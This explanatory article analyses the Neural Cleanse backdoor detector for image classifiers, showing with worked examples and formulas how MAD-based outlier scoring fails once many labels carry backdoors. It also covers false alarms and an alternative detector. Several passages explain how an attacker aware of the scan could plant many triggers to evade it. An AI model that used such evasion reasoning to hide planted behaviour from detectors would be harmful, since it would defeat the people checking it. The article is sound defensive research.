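# How median-absolute-deviation outlier scoring fails when a backdoored classifier has many infected labels

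## How a classifier is scanned for backdoors label by label

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or 43 kinds of traffic sign. A backdoor is behaviour trained into the network that changes its output when a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network performs normally on pictures without the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack. Training a good network can take weeks of computation, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished network. The trainer can then supply a network that scores very well on the user's own test pictures but misclassifies inputs of the trainer's choosing.

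The standard example comes from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a detection method on which many later ones build. A network that reads handwritten digits has learned to output "4" whenever a small white square, the trigger, appears in the bottom right corner. It classifies an unmodified 7 correctly, but outputs 4 when the square is added to a 7, a 5 or a 9. Label 4 is the infected label, meaning a label that some backdoor makes the model output. The source class is the true class of the picture that receives the trigger, such as 7. Because one trigger sends pictures of every class to a single label, this is an all-to-one attack.

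The attacker gets this result by training the network on a set in which some pictures carry both the square and the label 4. The attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures that receive the attacker's intended label, and it was 99.90% in the digit network that Wang and colleagues built. That network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 98.54%, against 98.88% for a network trained the same way without a backdoor, so a user who checks only accuracy would have no reason to suspect one.

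A backdoor trigger works on almost any picture, and the detection method relies on this. Someone has to put the backdoor into the network, whereas an ordinary adversarial example is a small change computed to fool an unmodified network on one particular picture. That change usually has no effect on other pictures.

### What the defender has to work with

The defender has the trained network, a set of correctly labelled clean pictures and enough computing power to run tests, but no access to the training data, which would contain any doctored pictures. The defender also does not know whether the network has a backdoor, what the trigger is or which label is infected. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) gives the examples of a government agency that buys a trained model without rights to the training set and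 a small company that adapts someone else's pretrained model for its customers.

Some simple checks fail in this situation. Searching the clean pictures for the trigger cannot work, because they do not contain it. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the network's ordinary mistakes lean towards one label, on the theory that a backdoor slightly affects normal behaviour, but this consistently missed the backdoor in their traffic-sign network.

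What they did instead was to reconstruct a trigger from the network itself. Trigger inversion is an optimisation that finds the smallest pattern making clean images receive a chosen label. The idea has lasted. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report on a multi-year programme in which the US intelligence research agency IARPA had teams compete to tell infected models from clean ones. They call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, with acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. (The teams entered newer techniques of their own, some of them built for text or for object detection, and used Neural Cleanse as a baseline to beat. The results are therefore evidence for the general approach and not for the original recipe.)

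### Inverting a trigger for one label

The method first needs a way to write down any possible trigger. Wang and colleagues use two arrays. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the original picture $x$ at that point. The triggered picture $x'$ is then

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j}) \cdot x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j} \cdot \Delta_{i,j,c}$$

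where $i$ and $j$ give the position of the pixel and $c$ the colour channel. Where the mask is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it completely. A mask value of 0.5 gives an even blend. The white square is the simple case: the mask is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, and the pattern is white. Real attacks at the time used only masks of 0s and 1s, but the values in between let an optimiser adjust the mask gradually by following gradients.

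The size of a trigger is the L1 norm of its mask, which here is the sum of the mask's entries. A solid 4×4 square has size 16, whatever its colour, and so does a faint pattern that covers 100 pixels at a mask value of 0.16. Size measures how much of the picture the trigger covers, which may not match how noticeable the trigger is to a person.

For a chosen label $y_t$, the optimiser then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

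$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \cdot |m|$$

over the defender's clean pictures. Here $f$ is the network and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the chosen label a high probability. The term $|m|$ is the trigger size, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts against a candidate.

Both terms are necessary. Minimizing the loss alone allows a useless solution for every label, such as covering the whole of any picture with a picture of a 4 to get the label 4. This works even on a clean network, so the existence of a pattern that produces a label is not evidence of a backdoor. With too much weight on size, the mask shrinks to nothing and the pictures keep their old labels. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the run so that more than 99% of the clean pictures get the chosen label, and they found that detection was not sensitive to the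 exact threshold. The run produces $m$ and $\Delta$, and detection uses the sum of the mask's values, which is the inverted trigger size for that label.

The defender repeats the run for every label, since any of them might be infected. A network with 10 labels therefore yields 10 inverted triggers and 10 sizes. Each run pools pictures from all the other classes, so it measures how large a trigger must be to move all of them into the label. It could miss a backdoor that works only on pictures from one source class.

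Running the optimisation in full for every label is slow. For a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, each run took 14.6 seconds on average and the full scan took 5.2 hours. For the largest networks in the study, a full scan could take up to 17 days. Because the ranking of labels by trigger size settles after roughly ten iterations, Wang and colleagues stop all the runs early and finish only the 100 labels with the smallest triggers, plus another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal trigger size. This cut the face recogniser's scan to 1.3 hours and left the final score almost unchanged. Reese and colleagues describe K-Arm, a scanner that repeatedly chooses which label to optimise next based on how quickly its trigger is shrinking, with some randomness so that it does not permanently drop the right label. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with methods that invert every label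 in full.

### Why an infected label should need a smaller trigger

The argument is short. Suppose the attacker has planted a trigger $T_t$ that sends any picture to label $t$. Then the smallest pattern that sends every picture to $t$ cannot be larger than $T_t$, because $T_t$ already does the job. A label with no backdoor has no such shortcut, and the optimiser has to override the features that make a 7 look like a 7, which usually means changing a lot of the picture. Writing $\delta_{\forall \to i}$ for the smallest change that sends all pictures to label $i$, Wang and colleagues put this as

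$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

The first half of this line, that the inverted trigger is no larger than the planted one, follows almost from the definition of a backdoor. It can fail if the planted trigger does not work on a few per cent of pictures, and so does not quite meet the 99% requirement, or if the optimiser misses the true minimum. The second half, that the planted trigger is *much* smaller than anything a clean label needs, is an assumption about the attacker, who presumably wants the trigger to go unnoticed, and about the classes, which must be hard to turn into one another. Reese and colleagues list a similar limitation of trigger inversion in general, which is that it assumes the trigger is consistent and small.

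Wang and colleagues tested the argument on six infected networks, each with one infected label. They built four using the BadNets method: a digit reader (trained on MNIST), a traffic-sign reader (GTSRB) and two face recognisers (YouTube Face and PubFig). Each had a white square covering roughly 1% of the picture as its trigger. The other two were face recognisers that the inventors of the Trojan Attack had already infected. In that technique, the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons inside the network. The triggers in these two networks, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the picture.

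| Infected network | Labels | Attack success rate | Planted trigger size | Inverted trigger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.90% | 16 | 12.00 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 97.40% | 16 | 14.71 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 97.20% | 25 | 22.79 |
| PubFig | 65 | 97.03% | 576 | 171.11 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 99.9% | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 97.6% | 3,598 | 574.24 |

In every case the inverted trigger was smaller than the planted one, as expected. For the white squares, it also appeared in the same place and looked similar, with a few pixels missing or off-colour. For the Trojan Attack models, it looked nothing like the original, appeared elsewhere in the picture, and was between a sixth and an eleventh of the size. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of attacking through particular neurons, which makes the network respond to a wider range of patterns, and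 the optimiser finds the smallest of them. The planted trigger's size is therefore only an upper limit on the inverted trigger's size, which depends on what the network learned and can be far smaller.

### The original results with one infected label

In the last step, Wang and colleagues give each label an anomaly index, which is the distance between its trigger size and the median size, divided by the typical spread. They flag a label if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

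All six infected networks had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. In each infected network, the trigger for the infected label was much smaller than the trigger for any other label. These runs mostly used the training pictures for inversion, which a real defender would not have, so the study repeated them with half of the test pictures. The infected networks were again above 3 and the clean ones below 2.

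The separation is clean, but the sample is small. The two Trojan Attack models come from the same uninfected network, so the comparison has only five clean networks. The method also flagged some labels that had no backdoor, one in Trojan Square and 23 in the infected YouTube Face network, although it flagged none in the clean version of the YouTube Face network. Wang and colleagues did not regard this as a practical problem, because the flagged labels were easier to reach than the rest and repairing them lowered accuracy by less than 1%. That reasoning is fair for deciding whether to repair the network, but it is less reassuring if the flag is supposed to identify what an attacker did.

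A more recent retest suggests that false alarms are the larger weakness even when only one label is infected. Yang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with 10 clean pictures per class on networks whose attackers had doctored as little of the training data as they could, in some cases 0.1% where the original study had used 10 to 20%. Each figure covers 50 trials (ten networks scanned five times each), and a detection counts only if the method also names the right label. Neural Cleanse detected the all-to-one BadNets attack in 90% of trials on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 72% on GTSRB and 100% on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet. But it correctly passed clean networks in only 72%, 62% and 10% of trials on the same datasets. Because nine out of ten clean scans on TinyImageNet raised an alarm, an alarm there was weak evidence of a backdoor.

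The low poisoning rates cannot explain those false alarms, because a clean network has no poisoned data. The small number of clean pictures might contribute. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that some classes have such strong or distinctive features that they look like outliers even in a clean network. If so, the gap between infected and clean labels is less reliable than it appeared in the six original networks.

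### The assumption that most labels are clean

The procedure has no preset threshold below which a size counts as small. It can only compare each label's size with those of the other labels in the same suspect network, so a size of 16 is suspicious if the others need 60 or 70 but not if they need 15. The comparison therefore makes sense only if most of those labels are clean.

Wang and colleagues allow for more than one infected label in a network but assume that "the majority of labels remain uninfected". They reason that backdoors depend on stealth and that an attacker is "unlikely to risk detection by embedding many backdoors into a single model".

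That reason, which concerns the attacker's incentives, holds only while each extra backdoor makes detection more likely. Extra backdoors may make detection less likely when the detector compares each label with the others, because every additional infected label makes small triggers look more normal. An attacker who knows how the scan works would then have a motive to plant many. Wang and colleagues found in their own tests that the flagging step stops working once enough labels are infected.

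## How the anomaly index is computed and how many infected labels it tolerates

Trigger inversion gives the defender one trigger size per label. The defender then has to decide whether the smallest is abnormally small, which requires a measure of the typical size and of how much sizes typically vary. The mean and standard deviation have a drawback here because the suspicious value itself affects both.

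*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Suppose someone records the fourth as 63.1. The mean jumps from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value is then only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags everything beyond 2.5 misses it. This error is called masking, in which outliers distort the baseline so much that a test against it does not flag them. In the opposite error, called swamping, ordinary values come to look like outliers.

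### The median, the MAD and the cut at 2

Wang and colleagues use medians instead of the mean. The median is the middle value in sorted order, or the average of the two middle values if the count is even. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the values' distances from that median. For the five lengths, the median is 6.28 and the MAD is 0.03, both before and after the recording error. With this median and MAD, the wrong value scores more than 1,200.

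The MAD is smaller than the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre, so the median distance from the centre is 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying by 1/0.6745, which is 1.4826, turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation, as Akinshin (2022), in *Finite-sample bias-correction factors for the median absolute deviation*, derives. (Rousseeuw and Hubert build the constant into the MAD itself. Here the MAD is the plain median distance and the constant appears separately.)

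Writing $s_i$ for the inverted trigger size of label $i$, the anomaly index is

$$A_i = \frac{|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}(s)}$$

The threshold of 2 applies only to labels whose triggers are smaller than the median, because an unusually large trigger only means the label is hard to reach. The network's anomaly index is that of its smallest trigger.

These ideas come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad values cannot ruin. Wang and colleagues cite a 1974 paper by Frank Hampel for the claim that the MAD is resilient to multiple outliers. Akinshin counts that paper among the first to mention the MAD, although Hampel attributed the measure to Gauss. The usual argument for the MAD is that it has the best possible breakdown point, a claim for which Akinshin cites Rousseeuw and Croux's *Alternatives to the median absolute deviation* (1993).

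The cutoff of 2 is lower than some others in use. Rousseeuw and Hubert use 2.5. The default in netneurotools, a Python toolbox for brain-network research, is 3.5, following a 1993 handbook by Boris Iglewicz and David Hoaglin. Work on backdoor detection has kept the cutoff at 2, which *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) adopts as the convention of the field.

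### What a 50% breakdown point guarantees

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data whose replacement can push the estimate arbitrarily far away. For the mean, replacing one value is enough. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the exact counts for the median and the MAD. With 10 values, breaking either one takes 5 replacements, provided that no two values coincide. With 43 values, it takes 22 for the median and 21 for the MAD. No estimate of the centre that shifts with the data can have a breakdown point above about half, because outliers can't be distinguished from regular values once they are the majority.

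The test needs a majority of clean labels, but a clean majority does not guarantee that it works. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* applies the same index to models trained by different servers, and requires fewer malicious servers than honest ones so that the MAD can still detect the outliers.

The guarantee is only that the median and the MAD stay finite. The anomaly index is a ratio with the MAD in its denominator, so a MAD that triples is still finite but divides every index by three. For trigger sizes, the guarantee adds nothing, because a size always lies between zero and the number of pixels. Both estimates would therefore stay finite whatever the attacker did.

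Statisticians have studied the rule for identifying outliers separately from the estimates it uses. *The identification of multiple outliers* (1993) compares rules based on robust estimates with rules based on outward testing. Both kinds reach the highest possible breakdown point, but the robust ones behave better in the worst case, so rules with the same breakdown point can still identify different outliers.

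### Ten labels worked through

A small constructed example shows how the index fails before breakdown. A ten-label network has inverted trigger sizes of 12, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 110 and 120, and the label at 12 is infected. The median is 87.5. The distances from it are 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 7.5, 12.5, 12.5, 17.5, 22.5, 32.5 and 75.5, so the MAD is 12.5. The infected label's index is 75.5 / (1.4826 × 12.5), or 4.1, well above the cutoff.

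Now infect more labels, each time replacing the lowest remaining clean size, first by 14 and then by 16, 18 and 20.

| Infected labels | Median | MAD | 1.4826 × MAD | Index of the label at 12 | Size below which the rule flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 4.1 | 50.4 |
| 2 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 4.1 | 50.4 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 17.5 | 25.9 | 2.9 | 35.6 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 27.5 | 40.8 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
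| 5 | 55.0 | 40.5 | 60.0 | 0.7 | none |

The second backdoor doesn't change the median or the median absolute deviation, because the label that falls from 70 to 14 was already below the median and its distance from the median was already in the upper half of the distances. With three infected labels, the anomaly index drops but the rule still flags all three. With four, it flags none, although the largest infected size, 18, is about a fifth of the smallest clean one, 85.

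The median does not move until the fifth backdoor, so the anomaly index's entire fall from 4.1 to 1.9 comes from growth in the MAD. Each infected label puts a distance of about 70 at the top of the list of distances, which shifts the middle of the list towards clean labels farther from the median. With four infected labels, the middle lies between the distances of the clean labels at 110 and 120, so the two clean labels with the largest triggers determine the MAD used to score the small triggers.

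With five infected labels the median moves as well, to 55, a size that no label has. The label at 12 would still score 2.3 and be flagged if only the median had moved, but it would score 1.3 if only the MAD had grown. With both changes it scores 0.7, and even a trigger of size zero would score no more than 0.9.

The limit of three is particular to this arrangement. If the backdoors had landed on the labels with the largest clean sizes, the remaining clean sizes would be 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95, alongside the infected 12, 14, 16 and 18. The median would fall to 72.5, which lowers the infected labels' scores, but the clean labels would be closer together, which raises them. The label at 12 would score 2.04, just above the threshold, and the other three infected labels would go undetected. An attacker can learn these numbers only by running the scan, which anyone who can train the network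 can do.

Using the median and MAD lets the rule tolerate two more infected labels than it would with the mean and ordinary standard deviation. With the latter, the label at 12 would score 2.4 when it is the only infected label and 1.8 when there are two, so a second backdoor would hide both.

Estimates of spread with the same breakdown point can still produce different scores. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe $Q_n$, which also has a 50% breakdown point. It takes the distances between all pairs of values, selects the one about a quarter of the way up the ordered list, and multiplies it by 2.2219. In the example with four infected labels, $Q_n$ is 33.3 and the scaled MAD is 40.8. With $Q_n$, the label at 12 scores 2.3 against a median of 87.5. $Q_n$ is smaller here because the infected labels are close to each other, which adds short distances to the list. One constructed example is not enough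 reason to prefer $Q_n$ for scanning, but it shows that a 50% breakdown point is a poor guide to which labels get flagged.

Once more than half of the labels are infected, the infected labels determine the median. Suppose that seven labels are infected, with sizes 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24, and that the three clean ones have sizes 100, 110 and 120. The median is 21 and the MAD is only 6. The clean labels now score between 8.9 and 11.1, but the rule flags only unusually small sizes, and the infected label at 12 scores just 1.0. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics Part 1*, distinguishes the explosion of an estimate of spread from its implosion towards zero, and warns that implosion is a problem when the estimate is used as a denominator. Davies and Gather give an extreme case with eleven values, five of them equal, in which changing a single value makes the MAD exactly zero. Inverted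 trigger sizes will rarely be exactly equal, but identical triggers planted for many labels could produce sizes that are very close together.

### The gap that an infected label needs

The same reasoning gives a general formula if the clean sizes follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels be infected, with triggers far smaller than the clean ones. Also assume that there are many labels and that the attacker picks labels without regard to what their clean sizes would have been.

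The median comes first. Half of all labels must lie below it, and the infected labels already supply $\varepsilon$ of that half. Only $0.5 - \varepsilon$ has to come from the clean labels, which make up $1 - \varepsilon$ of the total, so the median sits below the clean mean. Its shift, in standard deviations, is

$$b = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2 - 2\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of values below a given point. Rousseeuw gives this same expression as the largest shift that a share $\varepsilon$ of outliers can cause in the median of normal data. Infected labels, which all lie on the small side, are thus as bad for the median as outliers can be.

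The MAD is the distance from the median within which half of all labels lie. No infected label lies that close, so the clean labels have to supply the entire half. In standard deviations, the distance $d$ satisfies

$$\Phi(d - b) - \Phi(-d - b) = \frac{1}{2 - 2\varepsilon}$$

which has to be solved numerically. The rule flags a label that lies more than $2 \times 1.4826 \times d$ below the median. Measured from the clean mean, the gap it needs is

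$$g = b + 2 \times 1.4826 \times d$$

| Share of labels infected | Part due to the median's shift ($b$) | Part due to the MAD ($2.97d$) | Gap needed ($g$), in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 2.29 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 2.77 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 3.68 | 4.2 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 5.76 | 6.7 |

The 0% row is the limiting case, in which a single infected label is too small a share of the labels to matter. As the infected share grows, the requirement rises slowly at first and then steeply, and it grows without bound as the share approaches one half. The MAD again accounts for most of the rise, about two thirds of it at 10% infected and four fifths at 40%. The median also moves here, unlike in the first four rows of the ten-label example, because the backdoors now infect labels that were above the median as well as below it.

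A trigger's size cannot be negative, so the largest possible gap is $\mu / \sigma$, the clean mean divided by the clean standard deviation. The share of infected labels the rule tolerates therefore depends on how much the clean sizes vary. If their standard deviation is 20% of their mean, the largest gap is 5, and the rule cannot flag any label when 40% are infected, however small the triggers are. If it is 30% of the mean, the largest gap is 3.3, and detection fails when just over 20% are infected. If it is 50% of the mean, even a single infected label with a trigger of size zero would only just reach the cutoff.

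In the first version of the ten-label example, the nine clean sizes have a mean of 91.7 and a standard deviation of 16.4. The largest possible gap is therefore 5.6 standard deviations, and the label at 12 has a gap of 4.9. Both lie between the requirements for 30% and 40%, which agrees with the direct calculation that three infected labels are detectable and four are not. Wang and colleagues measured similar limits in real networks, from roughly 19% to 37% of the labels.

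The normal model is only a guide to real networks, and its weakest assumption is probably that all labels are treated alike. A label that was easy to reach before the attack may end up with a smaller inverted trigger than one that was hard to reach. But the main conclusion does not depend on normality, because it only requires the infected labels to have the largest distances from the median. The MAD then has to come from a clean label farther from the median than it would without them.

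### False alarms when every label gets a test

The same cutoff can also cause false alarms when no label is infected. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. That error rate is low for one label, but the scan tests every label and flags the network as infected if any of them fails. With $n$ independent clean labels, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - (1 - 0.0228)^n$, which is about 21% for 10 labels and about 63% for 43.

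Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli describe the problem for outlier detection in general, where many methods check observations one at a time. They cite an earlier complaint that one well-known robust procedure may find "outliers everywhere", meaning that its real error rate may be far above the nominal 5% or 1%. They prefer tests that control the error across the whole sample.

A stricter cut reduces the false alarms but demands a larger gap:

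| Cut | False alarm, clean network with 10 labels | With 43 labels | With 1,283 labels | Gap needed at 30% infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 63% | nearly 100% | 4.2 |
| 2.5 | 6% | 23% | nearly 100% | 5.2 |
| 3.5 | 0.2% | 1% | 26% | 7.0 |

In the ten-label example, a threshold of 2 catches all three infected labels, but a threshold of 3.5 misses them all. Raising the threshold therefore reduces the risk of flagging clean labels but increases the risk of missing infected ones. Adjusting the threshold for the number of labels does not by itself keep infected labels out of the baseline.

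How well does the calculation fit real networks? The infected YouTube Face network had 1,282 clean labels, of which the normal model would put about 29 beyond the cut. Wang and colleagues' scan flagged 23. On that evidence the false alarms need no special explanation in terms of vulnerable labels, because testing so many labels would produce about as many by chance. (Their cheaper, partial scan of the same network flagged 9 clean ones.)

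But the clean version of the same network had no label with an anomaly index above 2. The chance of that under the normal model is practically zero, so the labels' sizes cannot have been independent draws from a normal distribution. Either the distribution's lower tail was much shorter than a normal one or the sizes were correlated, and this must have differed somehow in the infected network. The agreement between 23 and 29 is therefore weaker support for the model than it appears.

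Other tests only partly match the calculation. In the retest by Yang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse raised false alarms in 28% of scans of clean ten-class networks, where the calculation gives 21%. The rate was 38% against a calculated 63% on 43 traffic signs, and 90% against 60% on 40 TinyImageNet classes. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, scanned clean networks of four large designs on two datasets. Two of the four traffic-sign networks scored above 2, and none of the four ten-class networks did. More labels should produce more false alarms, so the difference is in the expected direction, but with four networks per dataset it could easily be chance. The formula is best used as an order-of-magnitude warning about false alarms.

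About 95% of clean, normally distributed values fall within two standard deviations of the center, which corresponds to an anomaly index of 2 or less. Wang and colleagues instead write that a value with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier, and Qiu and colleagues extend this to whole networks, writing that a network with a score above 2 is more than 95% likely to be infected. The probability that a flagged network is infected depends on how common backdoors are and how many labels the scan tested. Suppose that 10 of every 100 networks are infected and the scan catches all of them. With 10 labels, about 19 of the 90 clean networks would also be flagged, so only about a third of the flagged networks would be infected. With 43 labels, about one in seven would be.

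### Skewed sizes and small numbers of labels

Trigger sizes cannot fall below zero but have no comparable upper limit nearby, so there is no reason to expect their distribution to be symmetric. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and cite Rousseeuw and Croux for the point that the MAD also works on asymmetric distributions. The MAD may well remain a usable measure of spread for such distributions, but it pools distances above and below the median into one number, and the rule applies that number only to the lower side.

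The scan's error rates depend on which tail is longer. Suppose the logarithms of the clean sizes are normal with a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives a moderately long tail of large triggers. These widen the MAD, and the cut falls at about half the median size. Only about 0.3% of clean labels lie below it, compared with 2.3% in the symmetric case, and the false alarm rate for a 43-label network drops from 63% to about 12%. A tail like this would help to explain why the original clean networks all passed. If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead, the cut falls at about 3% of the median, so the scan almost never raises a false alarm but also misses almost every real trigger.

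A long tail of small triggers has the opposite effect and produces false alarms. Rousseeuw and Hubert note that the boxplot, which marks outliers with a symmetric rule, typically flags many regular values when the data are skewed. Here, a few classes that are naturally easy to reach would be enough to create a long lower tail. Yang and colleagues give a similar explanation for their false alarms. The defender cannot distinguish such a tail from a set of real backdoors by trigger size, since both consist of several labels with small triggers. Measuring the spread separately on each side of the median, often called a double MAD, addresses the skew but still estimates the lower spread from labels that may be infected.

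The constant 1.4826 is correct for an unlimited number of values, but in small samples the MAD tends to come out too low, so the constant should be slightly larger. In Akinshin's simulations, the right constant is about 1.62 for 10 values and 1.51 for 43. Using 1.4826 inflates the index by roughly 10% for a ten-label network and 2% for a 43-label traffic-sign network. For ten labels, this inflation alone would raise the false alarm rate from 21% to roughly 29%. Correcting the constant makes little difference to the ten-label example, where the corrected index is 2.7 with three infected labels and 1.7 with four.

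The correction fixes only the MAD's average. The MAD also varies a good deal between small samples, and a network whose middle labels have similar sizes will have a tiny MAD and a large index. With three labels, the median is the middle size and the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring sizes, so the rule flags the smallest trigger whenever the lower gap is more than 2.97 times the upper one. If the sizes are independent and normally distributed, this happens in about 23% of clean networks, whereas the simple formula for repeated tests gives 7%.

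Qiu and colleagues prove that the rule cannot flag either label of a two-class network, however small the trigger is. The median lies halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both labels are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, which is too low to flag either label.

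## Attacks that give many labels their own trigger

The most direct way to infect many labels is to repeat the all-to-one attack for several labels, giving each its own trigger and training all the backdoors into the same network. Someone who has all the triggers can then choose which of these labels the network outputs. Trigger inversion should work as before, but the scoring step should have trouble because the infected labels inflate the MAD.

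An attacker may have reasons to infect many labels, although Wang and colleagues assumed that attackers would infect few to stay hidden. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose office doors open by face recognition. An intruder who wants documents from several managers' offices has to pass as each of those managers. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) considers an attacker who poisons part of a dataset scraped from the web. The attacker is unlikely to know which of a large model's thousands of classes will matter, and so wants to control all of them.

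### How many infected labels the scan can handle

Wang and colleagues ran this attack against their own method. They gave each infected label a trigger with its own colour pattern and raised the number of infected labels until the scan stopped working.

| Network | Labels | Most infected labels the scan could handle | Share of labels | Gap the normal model requires at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
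| MNIST | 10 | 3 | 30% | 4.2 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 8 | 18.6% | 3.0 |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 | 36.9% | 5.7 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% | 4.1 |

The last column applies the earlier formula for normally distributed clean sizes and is in standard deviations. All four limits are well short of half the labels. They also differ by a factor of two, so no single percentage describes what the method tolerates. If the normal model is roughly right, the PubFig network did best because its clean trigger sizes varied little compared with the distance between clean and infected ones, and the traffic-sign network did worst because its clean sizes varied more. (The formula assumes many labels, so the MNIST figure is rough.)

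These limits apply to detecting that a network is infected, which is easier than identifying which labels are infected. For traffic signs, Wang and colleagues plot one anomaly index per network, averaged over ten rounds. That index reflects only the smallest trigger, so a network with eight backdoors can score above 2 even if the scan flags only some of the eight infected labels. Individual rounds can also fall below 2 when the average is above it.

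Guo, Wang and Liu (2020) repeated the traffic-sign test in *PoisHygiene* while evaluating their own detector. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the infected labels once at least 12 of the 43 labels (28%) were infected. The two studies agree fairly well. Detection becomes unreliable above eight infected labels and fails completely by 12.

PoisHygiene, the detector that Guo and colleagues propose, tests each label separately, using a second, healthy network trained for the same task. For each label, it starts from random noise and adjusts it until the suspect network assigns the label with high confidence and the healthy network gives it very low confidence. Two clean networks should mostly agree on which inputs belong to a label, so this should rarely succeed, but a backdoor creates inputs on which the suspect and healthy networks disagree. The method makes 100 attempts per label and counts the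 label as infected if more than half succeed. Because it does not compare labels with each other, additional infected labels do not distort its baseline. With 12 or more infected traffic-sign labels, PoisHygiene detected far more of them than Neural Cleanse did, without false alarms.

That result depends on having the healthy network. Guo and colleagues report that training one for traffic signs takes 30% of the clean dataset, or 22% if the defender starts from a network pretrained on other pictures. On CIFAR-10, a single healthy network gave a false alarm rate of 40%, and the defender needed four or five to lower it to about 10%. PoisHygiene is also vulnerable to an attacker who knows the healthy networks. When Guo and colleagues designed triggers against them, the share of successful attempts on an infected traffic sign fell from 96% to 20%, below the 50% cutoff. These triggers were large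 and conspicuous, so Guo and colleagues consider the attack impractical.

### The infected labels still had the smallest triggers

Wang and colleagues also looked at the trigger sizes behind the failed scores. Inversion recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, and the recovered triggers looked like the originals. They plotted the sizes for traffic-sign networks with 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 infected labels, and in each network every infected label had a smaller trigger than every clean label.

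At 13 infected labels, well past the point where the scan had stopped working, the right threshold on trigger size would still have separated infected labels from clean ones without error. The inversion had produced the information the defender needed, but the scoring step didn't use it. This suggests fixing the method by keeping the inversion and replacing the statistic.

This evidence is limited because the sizes come from a single round on one dataset, whereas the scores are averages over ten rounds. The order of the labels is also of limited help. Some labels will have the smallest sizes even in a clean network, so knowing that infected labels fall at the low end doesn't tell the defender how many there are, or whether there are any. A wide gap between two groups of sizes would be a strong hint of infection, but the gap alone would not show which group is abnormal, and there is only one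 group when every label has a backdoor.

### Repairing every label without a verdict

Wang and colleagues suggest that when the scores fail, a cautious defender can inspect the inverted triggers by eye, or treat every label as infected and repair them all.

To repair the network, the defender adds the inverted trigger to a fifth of a set of clean pictures, keeps the correct labels and trains the network on the whole set for one pass, so that it learns to give the right answer when the trigger is present. In the traffic-sign network with one infected label, this cut the attack success rate from 97.40% to 0.14%. When all 43 labels had a backdoor, repairing all of them cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%. Wang and colleagues report similar benefits for their other networks. They also found that a filter which rejects pictures that activate the same neurons as the inverted trigger still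 worked when many labels were infected.

For this type of attack, further training seems to need the inverted trigger to work. When Wang and colleagues trained the singly infected traffic-sign network on clean pictures alone, the attack still succeeded 95.69% of the time. The 2.83% is therefore good evidence that inversion had found usable triggers for almost all the labels, in a network with no clean label left as a comparison for the anomaly index.

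As a policy, repairing everything has several costs:

- The defender never learns whether the network had a backdoor. Someone deciding whether to trust a supplier, or whether to look for doctored data elsewhere, gets no answer.
- Clean networks go through the repair as well. With one infected label it lowered traffic-sign accuracy from 96.51% to 92.91%, and Wang and colleagues give no accuracy alongside the 2.83%.
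- The repair used a tenth of the training set, about 3,500 pictures for traffic signs. The later retest of Neural Cleanse with 10 clean pictures per class would have had 430.
- The shortcut that finishes inversion only for the most suspicious labels is no longer available, which roughly quadruples the scanning time for the YouTube Face network.

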